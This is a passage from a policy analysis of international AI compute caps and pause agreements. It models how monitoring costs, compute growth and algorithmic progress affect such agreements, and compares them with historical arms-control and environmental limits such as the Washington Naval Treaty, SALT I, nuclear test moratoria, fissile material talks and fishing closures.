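Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes. Suppose that inspections also reduce each country's payoff by 0.5 through lost secrecy, whether or not anyone cheats. Each country would then spend at most 1 on monitoring, and the agreement would fail before month 6. Coe and Vaynman's objection could therefore matter more than the expense of inspectors.

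These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took other inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Even with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, an attempt would succeed 68% of the time. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only that stage matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

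The general result is more robust than the dates. If a pause holds AI capabilities still while compute grows, a later attempt to cheat will take less time. *AI 2040* includes a five-year pause of this kind, which would need much cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation than Gan's main example assumes.

A freeze on new chips would stop compute growth from shrinking the window, but it would also stop that growth from reducing any undeclared stock's share of total compute. Negotiators therefore have reason to prefer a freeze if they worry most about a sudden breakout from declared data centres, and to let compute grow if they worry most about hidden ones.

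### Growth before the signature

Gan models a pause that has already begun and takes compute growth as given. Applying the results to chips bought during negotiations is therefore an inference, and the effect depends on who buys them.

For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, Gan gives a formula in which the window on the first day depends on how far the follower lags and on its compute relative to the leader's, but not on the world's total compute. If both countries multiplied their chips by ten during the talks and the follower stayed six months behind, the leader would have as long to respond as before.

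A follower that gains on the leader shortens the window. The table applies the formula to a follower six months behind, with Gan's other assumptions unchanged.

| Follower's compute | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement lasts, at Gan's monitoring cost | Agreement lasts, at half that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the leader's | 8.0 months | 3 months | 17 months |
| Half of the leader's | 6.0 months | Cannot start | 11 months |
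| Equal to the leader's | 4.4 months | Cannot start | 5 months |

If a follower grows from a quarter of the leader's compute to half during the talks, that growth could rule out an agreement that was possible at the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in the main example.

Buying more chips would not necessarily help the leader protect an agreement. A larger lead gives the leader more time to answer a violation, but it gives the follower less time to answer one by the leader. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks, and a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive once it equals a year's progress at the starting pace, cooperation lasts only until month 12.4.

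The result is also in tension with the bargaining models, in which a follower may build to get better terms and a leader may take a rival more seriously as the gap narrows. Near-equal countries have less time to respond to each other's violations, so they need better inspections before they can sign an agreement.

### A lower cap for the same level of danger

Because better algorithms loosen a fixed FLOP limit every year, a later treaty would need a lower cap to prevent the same danger. If each year's improvements divide the compute needed for a given capability by g, a cap that would allow only that capability falls after t years to

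original cap / gᵗ

The rate of progress is uncertain, so the table uses three assumed rates. It starts with the strictest published cap, Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Equivalent cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ |

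If progress is threefold per year, a two-year delay lowers the cap to about a ninth of its original level. After a little over four years, the cap would fall to 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft now only begins to require monitoring.

Small private clusters would become a problem if the cap had to be lowered. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would take about four years to complete a banned run under the present cap, but only 23 weeks if the cap had to be nine times lower. Restoring the four-year margin would mean leaving fewer than two chips unmonitored, so inspectors would have to deal with many more owners.

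A lower cap would also forbid more ordinary commercial work, so each government would give up more by signing. By then, more of the models already in use would exceed the cap.

The calculation assumes that small training runs benefit from new methods as much as large ones. If many methods work only at large scale, the cap can fall more slowly.

Not all of the decline is due to delay. Algorithms would keep improving under a treaty signed today, unless it restricted research or left researchers with too little compute for experiments. Suppose the treaty would slow algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year. The equivalent cap after two years would then be 2.5 × 10²³ with the treaty and 1.1 × 10²³ without it. Waiting accounts only for the difference between these caps, which would be zero if the treaty did not slow research.

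### The case for waiting

Governments that wait may learn how dangerous advanced AI is before they have to give anything up. *Technology Transfers for Climate Change* (Elsayyad and Morath, 2016) models the same choice in climate policy, where governments that act later can use better information but delay causes irreversible damage. In AI, growth in the number of chips is easier to reverse than the spread of better algorithms.

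Clearer evidence of danger might also produce the political will that a treaty needs. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is already growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of Americans opposed developing it until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

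This evidence shows concern among researchers and the public, and some willingness to found safety institutes. It reveals much less about how bad American and Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be, which is what matters in the model. Concern could also grow too slowly, because if the required cap falls to a ninth of its level in two years, governments need considerably more political will to sign the later treaty than the earlier one.

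Better verification is a stronger reason to wait, because it could both lower the cost of monitoring and protect secrets. Aarne and Petrie think that governments could set up a basic version of their system relatively quickly and reach very high assurance with enough time. But most of the world's chips would lack the new hardware at first. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5 times a year, chips added over the next two years will make up 84% of it. Installing security processors in all new chips from the start would cover that 84%, while waiting two years without them would leave inspectors with over six times as much unequipped compute as there is now.

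Gan gives another reason why an agreement might not work immediately. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI is more dangerous than the main example assumes, and a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart after discovering a violation, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. Because both countries have stopped advancing during that research, the scenario is a reason to do safety research before relying on deterrence, but not a reason to race while the talks continue.

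A government that doesn't want to wait could make it easier for its rival to act early. Elsayyad and Morath find that countries have an incentive to share technology that cuts the cost of climate protection, because the recipients may then act sooner. Sharing inspection equipment or safety methods might likewise lead a rival to join a compute agreement sooner, but the rival would first have to trust the equipment, and some safety methods could also help it build more capable AI.

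## What did states do before earlier arms limits took effect?

The bargaining models predict that governments will build up before a limit takes effect, but an ordinary arms race looks much the same from outside. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each government had planned before the talks and what the limit would count. Both are at least partly known for battleships, missiles, nuclear tests and bomb material.

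### Battleships in 1921

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had plans for large new battleships. In July 1921 the American government asked the other powers whether they would attend a conference on limiting arms. On its first day, 12 November, the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, presented a detailed plan to scrap 66 ships, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). The total included four battleships that Britain had authorised but not started building, so even planned ships counted as a concession.

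According to *Disarmament*, a newspaper report from the time, Hughes wanted the limits to reflect existing naval strength. He arrived at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Other press reports suggested that the Americans had counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, so a half-built battleship counted for half its size. Under these rules, a country could raise its share by starting a ship, but it would have to finish the ship to keep it, because the plan would have scrapped almost every unfinished one.

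The Japanese battleship *Mutsu* was a borderline case. Hughes treated it as unfinished, while Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in service. Japan had commissioned it on 24 October, 19 days before the speech, according to MaritimeQuest's *Mutsu* (2007). The ship was late, even though the timing looks suspicious. In February, before anyone had proposed the conference, a British parliamentary answer in Hansard (1921) had given its probable completion date as the middle of the year.

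Japan accepted the ratio, but its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, made an "earnest plea" to keep the battleship *Mutsu*, according to Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*. Keeping it would give Japan two ships of the latest design. The Americans agreed on condition that they could finish two of their own ships, which were about 90% complete, and scrap two older ones. The official statement in Press Association's *Smaller Navies* named the two to be finished as *Colorado* and *Washington*, although the United States finished *West Virginia* instead of *Washington*. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it gained the right to build two new ones, as Naval Gazing (2018) explains. The naval history site Navy General Board counts five more battleships in the final treaty than in Hughes's opening plan, and attributes all five to the dispute over *Mutsu*. The final limits were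 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

The American programme of ten battleships and six battle-cruisers dated from 1916, so an expected treaty can't explain it either. By November 1921 one ship was complete and some of the others were 60 to 80% complete, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. The programme still helped Hughes, because he could offer to stop it, and 13 of the 16 ships were on the treaty's disposal list. Katō recognised that Japan could gain from limits that forced the Americans to cut their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

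Without the Washington Conference, the United States would probably have finished at least its most advanced ships. How many more ships the three countries would have built is less clear, since all of them wanted to spend less on their navies. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that Hughes also agreed not to strengthen American bases in the western Pacific, partly because he expected Congress to refuse the money. He therefore got something in return for giving up improvements that the United States was unlikely to make.

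### Missile launchers and bargaining chips

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years but, unlike Hughes's plan, let them keep unfinished ones. *1972 SALT I* (1972) set the baseline for submarine missiles at the number "operational and under construction" on the day of signing. For land-based missiles, it banned new construction only from 1 July, five weeks after the signing.

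The 1972 SALT agreement counted a submarine as soon as work on it began. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine a year, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the signing. The notes projected that it could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, which implies that it had about 40 at the time. The agreement allowed up to 62, but the Soviet Union had to give up older launchers for any submarines beyond those already built or under construction at signing. At the Soviet rate of production, signing a year later would have added eight or nine submarines to the number it could have without giving up older launchers.

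There is little sign that the Soviet Union sped up its buildup because it expected limits. Both sides were building up during the talks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the Soviet Union would probably have built submarines even if it had expected no agreement. Even the briefing notes, which defend the agreement, say that it might not have intended to add any more land-based missiles. Their projection for submarines may be too high, since a larger projected Soviet fleet made the freeze look more valuable.

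The American side used the term "bargaining chip" for a weapons programme that a government continues partly so that it can offer to give it up. In the terms of Beccherle and Tirole's model, such a programme works by worsening the other side's outside option, which is what it can expect if there is no agreement. The Nixon administration defended its Safeguard missile-defence system to Congress partly as a bargaining chip, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems in a separate treaty signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement.

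It is hard to say whether Safeguard led to any Soviet restraint. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, both governments already doubted that missile defences were worth their cost, which made agreement easier. The United States completed the one site it had under way, in North Dakota, and mothballed it in 1975 as too expensive.

The United States had 41 submarines and was not building more. According to the briefing notes, a new type could not have entered service before 1978 or 1979 even if developed at full speed, and by then the freeze would have expired. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by accepting a ceiling on its submarines, while the Soviet Union gave up production that was already running.

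A state can also end up keeping a weapon it developed as a bargaining chip. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, backed long-range cruise missiles in 1973 partly as something to trade in the next round of talks. The armed services came to value them, and the United States deployed them in the 1980s.

### Nuclear tests before a deadline

A test ban, like a training cap, applies from a set date, regardless of what a country did before then. A country keeps whatever it learned from earlier tests, so any government with tests in preparation has a reason to carry them out before the ban starts.

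On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, days after finishing its largest test series so far. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. On 22 August President Eisenhower said that the United States would suspend its own tests for a year once negotiations began, and set 31 October as the date, which gave American weapons laboratories 70 days' notice.

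A letter written a few days later is the most direct evidence of pre-agreement build-up in any of these cases. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, John McCone told Eisenhower that his commission and the Defense Department had reviewed their needs "in light of the anticipated test suspension". They wanted to carry out nine nuclear explosions in Nevada before the deadline, six of them already planned for the autumn, and up to seven safety tests to check that an accident would not set off a nuclear explosion. Eisenhower approved the request on 29 August, after McCone had given up a high-yield missile warhead test in the Pacific.

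The deadline at first added three explosions to a plan of six, but the programme then grew. By 30 October the United States had set off 37 devices in Nevada, 22 of them in the last 15 days. Many of the 37 were safety tests. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) counts 77 American tests in 1958, more than in the three previous record years combined, and attributes the surge partly to the coming moratorium and partly to the arms race. The arms race explains most of the 35 tests in the Pacific that spring and summer, because the commission had planned that series by January, before the Soviet announcement.

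The rush to test before the moratorium reduced its benefit but did not cancel it. The moratorium still took effect and lasted until 1961. The United States had averaged fewer than 26 tests a year in the three previous record years. At that rate, the pause of nearly three years prevented about 70 American tests, roughly twice as many as the whole Nevada series.

France and China both carried out a last series of nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. France had not tested since 1991, but in June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of up to eight tests. He said France needed them to be sure of its weapons and to develop computer simulations that would replace testing, and he promised to sign the treaty afterwards. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. China tested six times during the negotiations,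 or about twice a year, compared with roughly once a year over the previous decade. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature.

France's nuclear tests were more clearly a response to a deadline than China's, because France had not been testing just before them. But Chirac had also replaced a president who opposed further tests, so France might have resumed even without a test ban treaty coming. China conducted only a few extra tests, and its programme was small enough that chance or ordinary scheduling could explain the increase. Both countries signed the treaty, and completing their tests first probably made that easier.

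### Fissile material and Pakistan's objection

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the fissile materials in nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed a treaty to ban producing more of them for weapons since December 1993, when the UN General Assembly called for negotiations. Most versions of this fissile material cutoff treaty would let each country keep its existing stocks, so the effect would resemble a cap on chip production.

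The five main nuclear powers would give up very little under a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States stopped making highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium for weapons between 1962 and 1996, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces*. The Soviet Union stopped making HEU for weapons in 1988, and Russia closed its last plutonium-production reactor in 2010. India and Pakistan are still producing fissile material for weapons, and Israel is believed to be producing plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts.

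Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. It can do this alone because the conference operates by consensus. Mian and Nayyar's *Playing the Nuclear Game* traces the objection to the 1990s, when a Pakistani ambassador said that his country could not "freeze inequality" with India. In 2025 Pakistan told a UN committee that a treaty limited to future production was a "non-starter" and a "cost-free endeavour" for its main supporters.

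Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, Zamir Akram, gave a franker explanation in an October 2011 interview with Arms Control Today, *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*. Asked why Pakistan did not want to freeze stocks of fissile material while the gap with India was small, he answered that it first needed to "enhance our own capabilities". A treaty signed then would have denied Pakistan the chance to close the gap. The interviewer pointed out that India could expand faster, so waiting might widen the gap. Akram replied that Pakistan needed enough material for a credible deterrent even if some gap remained, and that he could not say how much that was.

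Stock estimates show what happened while Pakistan waited. The 2009 figures are Mian and Nayyar's, and those for the start of 2025 are SIPRI's.

| Tonnes | Pakistan, 2009 | Pakistan, 2025 | India, 2009 | India, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU for weapons | 2 | 5.5 ± 1.6 | None known | None known |
| Plutonium for weapons | 0.1 | 0.62 ± 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| Separated reactor-grade plutonium outside inspections | None known | None known | Almost 7 | 11 ± 6 |

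Mian and Nayyar assume that a simple weapon needs 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, 5 kg of weapons plutonium or perhaps 10 kg of reactor-grade plutonium. On those assumptions, Pakistan's stock grew from enough for 100 weapons to enough for about 340. India's weapons plutonium would make only about 145, but adding its reactor-grade plutonium brings the total to about 1,250. With reactor-grade plutonium included, India's total fell from about eight times Pakistan's to less than four times.

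These comparisons are rough. Mian and Nayyar expected India to have 1 to 1.5 tonnes of weapons plutonium by 2020, and the newer estimate is barely higher than their estimate for 2009, so analysts have probably revised their assumptions as well as adding new production. Annual growth is also small compared with the uncertainty. IPFM's *Countries* page put Pakistan's stock at 5.3 tonnes of HEU and 0.58 tonnes of plutonium at the start of 2024. The material added by the start of 2025 would be enough for about 16 weapons, while the error margin on the HEU alone is equivalent to 64 weapons.

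Pakistan would probably have expanded production without any talks. It was already building two more plutonium reactors when it began to block the talks, and satellite images from late 2006 showed work on new plants to extract the plutonium. Mian and Nayyar list several other motives: rivalry with India's larger conventional forces, a move to lighter plutonium weapons, and the interests of the officials who run the nuclear complex. They also quote a Pakistani foreign minister who said in 1998 that Pakistan had enough material to sign a treaty. Akram attributes the change in position to a 2008 exemption that let India import nuclear fuel, which freed India's own uranium for weapons.

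Akram also said that Pakistan would agree to negotiate if it received the same exemption, even under an ambiguous mandate. This suggests that Pakistan was using its veto to bargain for nuclear trade and equal status, as well as to gain time. *Pakistan and the FMCT* (2012), an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, questioned whether Pakistan really wanted a treaty covering existing stocks. Such a treaty would require inspectors to verify those stocks, which no Pakistani authority would permit, and would have to begin with the production freeze that Pakistan rejects. Other governments may have been happy to let Pakistan take the blame. Mian and Nayyar quote Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, telling President Clinton in 1999 that Israel would never sign.

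Pakistan's worry about existing stocks of fissile material is reasonable, even though its own production makes the problem worse. Unlike chips, fissile material keeps its value for decades. France removed some from weapons when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s, and IPFM reports that France now says it will use that material for new weapons as necessary. A ban on production would not have prevented this.

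### Notice, baselines and delay

The baseline rule explains some of what states did, but they also needed enough time to act on it.

| Limit | Time from proposal to limit | What it took to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | 7 months | Nearly three and a half years to build *Mutsu* |
| Soviet missile submarines, 1972 | About four years | Starting construction, at eight or nine a year |
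| American nuclear tests, 1958 | 70 days | Weeks, for tests already in preparation |
| Fissile material | 33 years so far, with no limit | Years to build a reactor, then steady production |

The time between the American invitation and the naval treaty was too short to build a battleship, so the only quick gain was to finish one that was nearly complete. The weapons laboratories could carry out nuclear tests within weeks, and they did. Pakistan had time to build whole reactors. AI chips are more like the tests than the battleships, because a buyer with money and a supplier can add them in much less time than an ordinary negotiation takes.

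A government that plans to propose a limit knows about it before anyone else, so it can finish its own work before announcing the proposal. In March 1958, the Soviet Union completed a series of nuclear tests before it announced a halt. It gave only a week's notice of another halt in 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Measuring a buildup only from the public announcement would miss anything the government did earlier.

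Building up arms beforehand had no consistent effect on whether states agreed. The dispute over *Mutsu* was settled in about a month, but the settlement allowed everyone extra ships. Soviet submarine production gave the United States a reason to want a freeze soon, even one that left the numbers unequal. Testing before a deadline made it easier for governments to stop testing. Only the fissile material talks have remained deadlocked, and in those talks the country that objects to the baseline also has a veto.

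### Competition outside the limits

SALT I limited missile launchers, so both sides could still add bombers and fit their missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States was already working on submarine missiles of this kind when the talks began, so the limit did not start this competition.

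After 1922, the three navies turned to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build, so they competed in building large ones until another treaty capped those in 1930. The United States also finished two cancelled capital ships, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, as aircraft carriers, and Japan did the same with *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The Washington treaty allowed carriers up to a separate tonnage limit, so the money already spent on these ships was not entirely wasted.

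The United States carried out 96 nuclear tests in 1962, its highest yearly total, when a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere seemed close. After that ban came into force in 1963, the nuclear powers that had signed it continued testing underground.

### Talks that produced no build-up

These negotiations attract attention partly because some country was visibly building or testing at the time, so they can't show how often an expected limit causes a build-up. Other countries in the same talks did not build up. Britain started no battleships between the American invitation and the treaty, although its ratio depended on existing strength. China and the United States had stopped making fissile material for weapons before the General Assembly asked for a ban in 1993, and neither resumed production to enter a treaty with a larger stockpile. Russia kept its plutonium reactors running until 2010,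 but promised the United States in 1997 not to use the new material in weapons.

Britain, the United States and Russia had little to gain from producing more fissile material. Britain wanted to save money, and the other two already had far more than they needed. Pakistan, which considered itself behind, did build up its stock during the fissile material talks, though even now it holds about half a percent of the world's highly enriched uranium available for weapons. The United States, however, rushed its nuclear tests in 1958 even though its programme was already strong.

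President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, because he saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its own programme, so its largest build-up came after the agreement rather than before it.

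## What happened when environmental limits were announced in advance?

In the arms cases, nobody could observe what a government would have built if no limit had been coming. Environmental rules make this easier to estimate, because they often restrict some owners and leave similar ones alone. Researchers can compare the two groups before and after a rule is announced. If the groups start to behave differently, the difference may be an announcement effect, meaning that owners responded to a rule that did not yet apply. The comparison is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

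### Fishing before a closure

On 1 January 2015 the Pacific state of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to commercial fishing. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) traces the first online mention of a full closure to 1 September 2013, 16 months before the closure. It uses satellite records of fishing boats to compare fishing hours in the area with those around the Line and Gilbert Islands, which also belong to Kiribati. These islands lie 500 to 1,000 km away and have mostly the same kinds of tuna.

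Fishing in the two areas followed almost the same trend until August 2013. It then rose in the area due to close and stayed level in the comparison area. McDermott and colleagues estimated the increase at 130% relative to the comparison area. The extra fishing equalled the amount the closure prevented in its first 18 months, so the rush had about the same effect as delaying the closure by 18 months. That is a modest loss for a reserve that lasts decades, unless the rush pushed fish stocks too low to recover. The researchers could not observe the stocks directly.

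Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues dispute this explanation. They attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and report that fishing increased across several countries' waters and on the high seas. But a surge across the whole region should also have reached the comparison area, where fishing hardly changed. McDermott and colleagues' result also held after a correction for sea temperature, and the gap between the two areas opened in late 2013, before the 2014–2016 surge that the critics describe. However, an El Niño can affect neighbouring waters differently. Because there is only one closure to study, researchers cannot rule out that a local shift in where the tuna were caused at least part of the gap.

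Standard theory gave little reason to expect a rush to fish before the closure. Where anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until fishing no longer pays, so extra trips should lose money. McDermott and colleagues suggest that some fleets had privileged access to the area, either through Kiribati's fishing rules or because they knew the waters. Consistent with this, fleets increased their fishing roughly in proportion to how much they had fished there before, so the rush seems to have come from established users rather than newcomers.

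A later closure off the east coast of the United States did not set off a rush to fish before the ban. President Obama created a marine monument there on 15 September 2016 and banned most commercial fishing in it from 14 November. Tuna boats appeared inside the area during those two months, although none had fished there in the same months of 2014 or 2015. But *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* (Lynham, 2022) found a matching increase just outside the boundary, where no ban was coming. The fishing was good that autumn, so a comparison with earlier years alone would have wrongly suggested that the announcement drew the boats in.

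The American closure was a weak test, though, because boats had done less than 1% of their fishing inside the boundary, and the squid and mackerel seasons did not overlap with the two months of notice. McDermott and colleagues calculate that if every planned reserve triggered a rush like the one in Kiribati, the share of the world's fisheries that are overfished would rise temporarily from 65% to 72%. Lynham's result is a reason to doubt that every reserve would trigger such a rush.

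### Logging before the woodpeckers arrive

The US Endangered Species Act restricts logging on private land where a protected species lives. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner with red-cockaded woodpeckers had to protect 60 to 300 acres of pine for each colony, at an estimated cost of $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner without woodpeckers could cut freely. The birds nest mainly in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner could keep them away by felling trees before they reached that age.

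*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether landowners felled trees early to keep endangered red-cockaded woodpeckers from settling on their land and bringing logging restrictions. It used data on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990, and compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few or none, controlling for the age, species and value of the trees. The chance that an owner felled a stand of 50-year-old trees was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies within that distance.

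Owners near many colonies also cut about three years earlier on average than owners near few. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners cut decades early than that everyone cut slightly early. Their estimates imply that owners felled 5,000 to 15,000 extra acres, at most 1.6% of the suitable pine forest in the region. Under ideal conditions, that land could have held 25 to 76 colonies.

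The study's main weakness is that it compares places and has no data from before the rules. The plots near many colonies were mainly in one district, the Sandhills, and Lueck and Michael had no data on how far each plot was from a sawmill. If timber was cheaper to transport from the Sandhills, owners there might have cut more even without woodpeckers. Some of the estimates are also barely statistically significant.

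Other work on the same bird mostly supports the finding. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found more felling near known or suspected habitat. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found that forestry companies responded to the risk but other private owners did not. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early felling in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidelines that halved the protected acreage, and from 1995 it exempted owners from further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds. If fear of the rules had caused the felling, milder rules should have reduced it.

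Even in the 1980s the law may have helped the woodpeckers overall, because it stopped owners from felling trees where the birds already lived. Lueck and Michael could not estimate which effect was larger.

According to a newspaper report, landowners in North Carolina responded much more strongly in 1999. After the state's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area within a few months. The report had no comparison group, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

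### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

In November 1990 the United States passed a law to cap sulphur dioxide, which power stations release when they burn coal. The cap applied to the 263 dirtiest generating units from January 1995 and to most others from 2000. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) used the four-year gap to test the green paradox. If the theory was right, then before the cap took effect mines would cut their prices to sell more coal, and power stations would burn more coal and buy dirtier coal.

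Coal sold for immediate delivery (on the spot market) was 9% cheaper in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989, and the price penalty for sulphur grew by about 40%. The fall in price is weak evidence because it compares years rather than groups, and much of it comes from unusually high prices in 1988. Compared with 1989 alone, coal in 1991 was about 5 cents cheaper per million British thermal units (a unit of heat), rather than 14.

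Di Maria and colleagues found no significant difference in coal use between first-phase plants and other plants in the same states in any year from 1991 to 1994. However, first-phase plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their use by 14 to 17% relative to other first-phase plants. The coming cap may not explain all of this increase, because a plant that needed more coal for some other reason would probably also have bought it on the spot market. The increase did still appear when the study classified plants by their purchases over the whole period.

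The main weakness in the finding of no overall increase is that most of the comparison plants were themselves subject to the cap from 2000, so the study would miss any response that both groups shared. Di Maria and colleagues argue that the comparison plants could hardly have responded, because many already had to meet strict standards.

Plants also had little room to burn more coal. Many already ran close to full capacity around the clock, most coal came under contracts that lasted about ten years, and nobody would expand an old power station for four years of cheaper coal. A plant could not get a larger allowance by burning more after the announcement, because legislators based allowances on fuel use in 1985–1987, before President Bush proposed the programme in 1989.

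### Owners who held back or prepared

In the Acid Rain case, many plant owners began to comply before they had to. The coal that first-phase plants bought on the spot market contained 5 to 7% less sulphur than it would have if they had followed the comparison plants. The change began in 1991, four years before the cap took effect. By 1993 it was visible in all their purchases, including those under long-term contracts, which several plants had renegotiated to get cleaner coal.

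Some states required plants to submit a compliance plan for approval before the cap took effect. Plants in those states cut the sulphur in their coal by more than plants in other states did, so state regulators seem to have encouraged the cuts. A company that has to show a regulator how it will comply has less freedom to exploit the last years without a limit.

Public owners can also behave differently from private ones. Lueck and Michael found that endangered-species rules reduced logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest. The federal government manages these forests, and it gains nothing by cutting its trees early to escape its own law.

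Earlier limits on sulphur reduced investment in another way. The air-pollution laws of 1970 and 1977 set strict standards for new coal plants but exempted existing ones, a form of grandfathering. Because replacing a plant meant losing the exemption, owners kept their old boilers running longer, and emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped.

Shares in coal mining companies also lost value when President Bush proposed the limit in June 1989, according to a study that Di Maria and colleagues cite. The fall suggests that investors expected lower earnings, which are a reason to open fewer mines, but it doesn't show that anyone cancelled one.

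The Acid Rain study measures fuel purchases, so it provides little evidence about whether companies built fewer power stations. In the energy models described earlier, investors begin to leave coal ten years before a carbon price starts. The study can't test that prediction because its plants had only four years of notice and were already near retirement. Restraint is also harder to measure than a rush. Satellites record fishing boats, but nobody records the power stations that investors decided not to propose, so the measured cases probably make early building look more common than it is.

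### Refrigerants and a baseline in the future

Unlike the limits described so far, the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which limits the refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gave a larger allowance for producing or consuming more after the announcement. It froze China's production and consumption from 2024 at a baseline calculated partly from the years 2020 to 2022, which began more than three years after governments agreed on them.

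A factory that started in January 2022 counted in only one of the three baseline years, so it added a third as much to the average as one that ran throughout 2020–2022. Producers also had reason to expect quotas to be valuable. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reports that when China introduced quotas for the previous generation of refrigerants, the resulting shortage raised prices significantly. It also reports that some producers sped up the construction of HFC plants to be ready for the baseline years and compete for larger quotas.

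The growth of HFC production in China is the closest parallel to building chips before a chip cap, but the evidence that producers built factories to gain quota comes from the trade press, not from a scholarly estimate or an official finding. The industry was also growing quickly in any case. *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*, an article from the Australian trade body VASA, reports a thirtyfold increase in emissions since 2005, so producers might have built many of the same factories without a quota.

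Official measures are consistent with a rush to build capacity before the limits took effect, but don't prove one. On 28 December 2021, three Chinese ministries banned new or expanded capacity for five common HFCs from 1 January 2022, according to *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*, a notice from the environmental policy institute IGSD. The ban exempted projects that had already gone through environmental assessment, so companies that had started early could still finish. It came two years before the Kigali freeze, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. The ministries would have had little reason to hurry if they saw no danger of overbuilding, though they may have been acting mainly on climate policy.

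China's baseline was generous. In a statement titled *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth of world's*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complains that the cap leaves room for emissions to grow. VASA puts the room for extra consumption at up to 15%. Producers could have created this room by making more than they needed in the baseline years. But the Kigali formula also credits developing countries with part of their earlier allowance for older refrigerants, which would leave room for growth even if producers had not made extra.

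### Sorting the cases

| Limit | What it restricted | Basis of allowances | Notice | Ability to respond | Behaviour beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Islands, 2015 | Fishing | None, all fishing ended | 16 months | Quick, boats already existed | Fishing up 130%, cause disputed |
| US Atlantic monument, 2016 | Fishing | None for most fisheries | 2 months | Quick, but little to gain | No extra fishing |
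| Woodpecker rules, 1980s | Logging | None, limit depended on the birds | No fixed date | Quick, and cheap | 50-year-old stands 7 points more likely to be felled |
| North Carolina wetlands, 1999 | Draining land | Not known | A few months | Quick | 15 to 20 times a year's usual draining |
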